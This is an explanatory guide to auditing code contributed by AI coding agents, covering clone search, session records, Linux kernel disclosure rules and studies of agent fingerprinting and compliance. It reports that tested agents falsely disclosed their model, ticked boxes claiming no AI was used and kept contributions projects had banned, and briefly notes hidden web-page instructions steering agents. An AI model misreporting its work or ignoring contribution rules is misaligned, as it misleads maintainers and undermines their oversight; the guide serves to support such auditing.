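Clone searches for known vulnerabilities miss copied code that was safe in its original project but isn't safe in the new one. For example, a line of Linux kernel code that allocates memory with `GFP_KERNEL` is correct in any function that is allowed to pause. If an agent copies the line into a function that must not pause, it creates a vulnerability that the source doesn't have. A function that opens whatever file it is given may be harmless in a tool that people run on their own computers, but in a web service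 it could let a stranger read private files. To find these problems, a reviewer has to check what the copied code assumes about its inputs and about the code that calls it.

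## Auditing an agent's contributions to a critical codebase

When coding agents write much of the code in an important system, such as an operating system kernel, its maintainers need to know what code the agents adapted, where it came from, and what they read while working. This information can become important long after the code goes into use. Corbet (2026), in a reply on the Linux kernel's mailing list, recalls two reasons for recording which model helped with a change. If a copyright ruling goes against a model, or the model turns out to often introduce a certain kind of security flaw, maintainers can find the commits it may have affected. He doesn't predict whether either reason will prove useful.

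A file or web page can also contain hidden instructions meant to steer the agent. If reviewers know that an agent opened an untrusted page, they can check the changes it made afterward more carefully.

A clone search can't show whether code is correct or malicious. If an agent adds a line that makes a program accept expired certificates, the search will probably miss it, because the line is new or too short to match. A function copied from a well-tested library will match perfectly, even though it may be the safest code in the change. An audit of origin therefore has to run alongside testing and security review.

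### Finding the changes that agents wrote

Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace of AI coding agents (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 2026). They checked samples by hand to see how often each kind of trace was genuine. The ranges cover two snapshots of the repositories.

| Trace | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands' bot account | 100% |
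| Text in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 75–91% |
| A suffix on the developer's name | "(aider)" | 79–87% |
| The agent's configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | 92% |

Searching for agents' accounts is very precise but misses most of their activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching both accounts and commit messages identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, and the account search alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Some of the others may be mistakes, but even if a quarter were, the account search would have found only about 4%. These figures exclude commits that left no trace, and the number of those is unknown.

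A squash merge can also remove evidence of an agent's work, because it combines all the commits in a pull request into one and may drop the agent's name. An earlier dataset, AIDev, contains 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. An auditor who checks only commits or only pull requests could miss nearly everything one of these agents did.

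Configuration files reveal some agents that leave no other trace, but they don't show which code an agent wrote or whether anyone used the agent. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had commits that credited Claude.

Some projects tell agents not to identify themselves. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used a language model to sort the rules in instruction files from popular GitHub projects. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. Rules on pull requests more often required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%). Disclosure in a pull request is useful, but it stays on the hosting site and may not be in the project's git history.

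### Fingerprints in pull requests

When a pull request isn't labeled as an agent's work, an auditor can look for the agent's habits. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages. The classifier identified the agents with an F1 score of 0.97. However, it correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests, and the test included no pull requests from people.

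*AgenTag*, a follow-up by Ghaleb (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removed the text in which agents identify themselves. The new classifier separated agents from people with an F1 of 0.89 on balanced samples, but only 0.65 when it used the code alone. Most of the signal comes from how agents describe their changes, so a developer can remove much of it by rewriting the description.

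The follow-up also corrects the first study, which described Codex as writing unusually detailed, multi-line commit messages. Codex's messages are unusually short. The first study measured how much each feature helped the classifier, but not whether Codex scored high or low on it. The credit lines that agents add automatically had also made one-line messages from some other agents look longer.

These fingerprints are too unreliable to establish who wrote a particular change. When Ghaleb removed the identifying text, the F1 for recognising Claude Code from descriptions and commit messages fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Scores for the less common agents also fell on pull requests newer than the training data. For agents missing from the training data, the AUC was 0.84, which Ghaleb considers good enough for choosing what to review but not for deciding authorship. The "human" examples were also unreliable,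 since at least 5% of them disclosed AI help.

An organisation that runs its own agents can track which agent wrote which code by giving each agent its own account and storing the identifier of every commit with the session that produced it.

### Session records and line-level attribution

A session record is more useful than a label because it can show what the agent read as well as what it wrote. It should include the prompts, the model's version, every command and its output, and every edit. It should also keep a copy or hash of each file and web page the agent opened, because these can change later. Recording only the agent's file-reading tool would miss any files it reads with a shell command or through a subagent.

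The harness should write this record and store it where the agent can't change it. A summary the agent writes afterwards may leave out a source or invent one. Session records can also contain passwords and private code, so organisations need to restrict who can read them.

Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* recommends that contributors archive prompts and notes as if they were part of the program's source code. It also recommends that the commit log include machine-readable information giving the AI system's name and version and a short account of how it helped.

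Agent Trace is an open format for linking code, down to individual lines, to the models and conversations that produced it. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed a line, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it (Thoughtworks, *Agent Trace*, 2026). Thoughtworks, a consulting firm, reported early interest in the format from teams that need to trace changes.

*agentdiff*, a tool that uses the format, gives each record its own identifier, a timestamp, the name of the tool and the range of lines that each conversation produced. The identifier doesn't depend on the commit, so the record can survive a squash merge. This could prevent the kind of loss that hides Codex's commits, although later edits may move the lines.

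Agent Trace leaves storage to each tool, so an auditor may find that a record points to a conversation nobody kept. Linking a line to a conversation also doesn't identify the source of the code, so the auditor has to open the conversation and check which files the agent read.

### Disclosure in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has a written policy on AI help, which It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces to a 2025 maintainers' meeting. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line. Contributors use that line to certify their right to submit the code, and only a person can legally certify this. Whoever submits the change must review the code, check its licence and take full responsibility for it.

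Contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line. It originally named the agent and model, as in this example from the documentation:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The last two words are analysis tools. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) submitted a patch that replaced the agent and model with "LLM", arguing that the names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The documentation now uses this form:

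```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

The new line still shows that a model helped, but maintainers can no longer use it to find every commit from a particular model, which was the purpose Corbet described. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested instead recording how the contributor used the model, for example `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. That would help a reviewer decide what to check, but wouldn't identify the model. An organisation that wants to avoid advertising could keep the model's name in a separate session record.

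Many contributors appear to ignore the rule. Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. The real share of commits written with AI help is unknown, so an auditor can't assume the other 95% were written without it.

### Whether agents follow contribution rules

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, July 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 projects with written AI rules. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each had to fix an issue and prepare a pull request in a copy of the project that included its rules.

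The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting projects whose rule was in a file that the agent loads automatically. In one follow-up condition, the researchers quoted the rule in an automatically loaded file. In another, they let the agent finish, told it which rule it had broken and asked it to fix the problem. The table shows the range of compliance across the four agents.

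| Rule | No help | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't submit AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use truthfully | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

Feedback worked well when the agent only had to add something, but agents rarely withdrew finished work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs where it received feedback that the project banned AI contributions. According to the paper's abstract, reminders and quotations also improved verification, but in the results only feedback clearly did.

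The zeros for banned work warrant some caution. Someone had asked the agents for a fix, and nothing went to the project, so an agent might reasonably have left the decision to submit to its user. Each agent also had only about 30 runs, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. At most ten runs per agent tested the rule about leaving a step to a person.

False disclosures are a bigger problem for an auditor. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and in some runs an agent ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. An agent's own disclosure is therefore poor evidence of which model it used. Yang and colleagues recommend that the harness add the model's name, which is available to it from the run. They also recommend enforcing bans outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the merge.

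### An audit in seven steps

Suppose agents wrote 10,000 functions in a power company's control software over a year. An auditor who wants to know where the code came from could take these steps:

1. Define the unit and the corpus. The unit could be any function of at least 50 tokens. The corpus should include the company's other projects, the libraries it uses, a public archive, and every file and page in the session records. It is best to set the thresholds now, before any results can influence them.
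2. Find text matches. Look for identical functions, then for shared fingerprints. Set aside licence notices, generated files and code that a framework requires, and keep a list of what was removed.
3. Search for renamed and edited copies. Replace the names and use embeddings to find candidates, then compare each candidate with a detector that tolerates added lines.
4. Test the behaviour of selected functions. The agent-run tests in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* took at least two minutes per function on average, so testing all 10,000 against just one candidate each would take about two weeks of running time. Functions that protect something important, or contain unusual constants or rules, should come first.
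5. Compare the matches with independent controls, written from the same requirements and with the same surrounding code.
6. Read the session record for each remaining match. Check whether the agent opened the source or a copy of it before writing the function. If the harness has code referencing, its log may already link to a match.
7. Decide what the evidence supports, and what the project should do about it.

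The auditor should search the files in the session records separately in steps 2 and 3. There may be only a few thousand of them, so the auditor can use looser thresholds than when searching an archive of billions of files without getting too many accidental matches.

### False alarms among 10,000 functions

In step 4, a language model can choose which functions to test by judging whether each one behaves like its candidate source. The best judge described earlier had a recall of 68% at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 functions behave like their candidates. The judge would find 68 of them, but would also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. Its precision would be 68/167, or 41%.

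In general, if n of N functions are real matches, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = rn / (rn + f(N − n)).

| Real matches | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100 | 68 | 99 | 41% |
| 340 | 231 | 97 | 71% |

The rows for 30 and 340 use the lowest and highest rates of functional memorisation in the study by Meeus and colleagues. An ordinary project could have far fewer than 30, which would make the judge's precision even lower.

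The false positive rate affects precision more here than small errors in the recall do. With 100 real matches, a recall of 58% would still give a precision of 37%. If the false positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, precision would fall to 26%.

The calculation also assumes one candidate per function. If the judge compares each function with ten candidates and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for an unmatched function rises to almost 10%. That would produce about 950 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged functions would have a real match.

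The judge can still save a lot of work. Running behavioural tests on only the 167 functions it flagged would take about six hours instead of two weeks, and would remove most of the false alarms. It wouldn't recover the 32 real matches that the judge missed.

To estimate how many matches the search missed, the auditor can test a random sample of the functions it didn't flag. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 32 real matches remain among 9,833 unflagged functions, a sample of 300 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

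### Deciding what a match means

The table gives reasonable conclusions for some common combinations of evidence.

| Match | Controls | Session record | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text match | Don't share it | Agent opened the source first | Very likely copied during the task |
| Long text match | Don't share it | Complete, with no access to a copy | Probably from the model's weights |
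| Long text match | Don't share it | Missing | Probably copied, by an unknown route |
| Same behaviour only | Share it | No access | The task probably explains it |
| None | Not applicable | Agent opened a close candidate | Possible rewrite |

For the last row, a reviewer should compare the two functions by hand. They may share an unusual algorithm or an odd mistake even if the detector found nothing. If they share neither, the auditor should leave the origin unresolved, because agents often open files they don't use.

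Whether a match counts as long depends on the kind of code. No fixed cut-off works for every project, so the auditor should compare the suspected copy's score with the controls' scores.

One control isn't enough, because similarity scores can vary widely even between identical runs of an agent. Even if none of ten controls contains a particular feature, the rate among similar independent programs could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Bringing that limit below 5% takes about 60 controls, all without the feature, which is worth the effort only for a function that really matters.

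A function whose origin is unresolved may be acceptable in a small internal tool. In a critical system, the owner might ask someone to rewrite such a function without looking at the suspected source, or keep it and watch that source for security fixes.

### What to report

An audit report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the search. It should list each detector's version and settings, the thresholds, the minimum match length and any code the auditor excluded. It should also give the date and coverage of every corpus, including gaps such as private repositories and unarchived web pages.

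The report should state how many functions went through each step, how many tests were inconclusive and how many sessions had no record. If the auditor identified agent-written changes by their labels, the report should note that the audit may have missed unlabelled changes. For language-model judges and controls, it should give the number of runs and every result.

A finding about one function might then look like this:

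> The 41-line function `retry_upload` most closely matches a 42-line function in another project, under GPL-3.0. The two share 38 lines, or 93% of the new function and 90% of the older one. None of ten controls shared more than six lines. The session record is complete, and the agent opened the older function's file four minutes before writing the new one. We conclude that the agent very likely copied the function during the task. We found three other copies of the older function and haven't established which is the original.

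The entry records the evidence for copying separately from any conclusion about who wrote the code first. If another copy turns out to be older or to have a different licence, the project can revise that part of the finding without repeating the rest of the audit.
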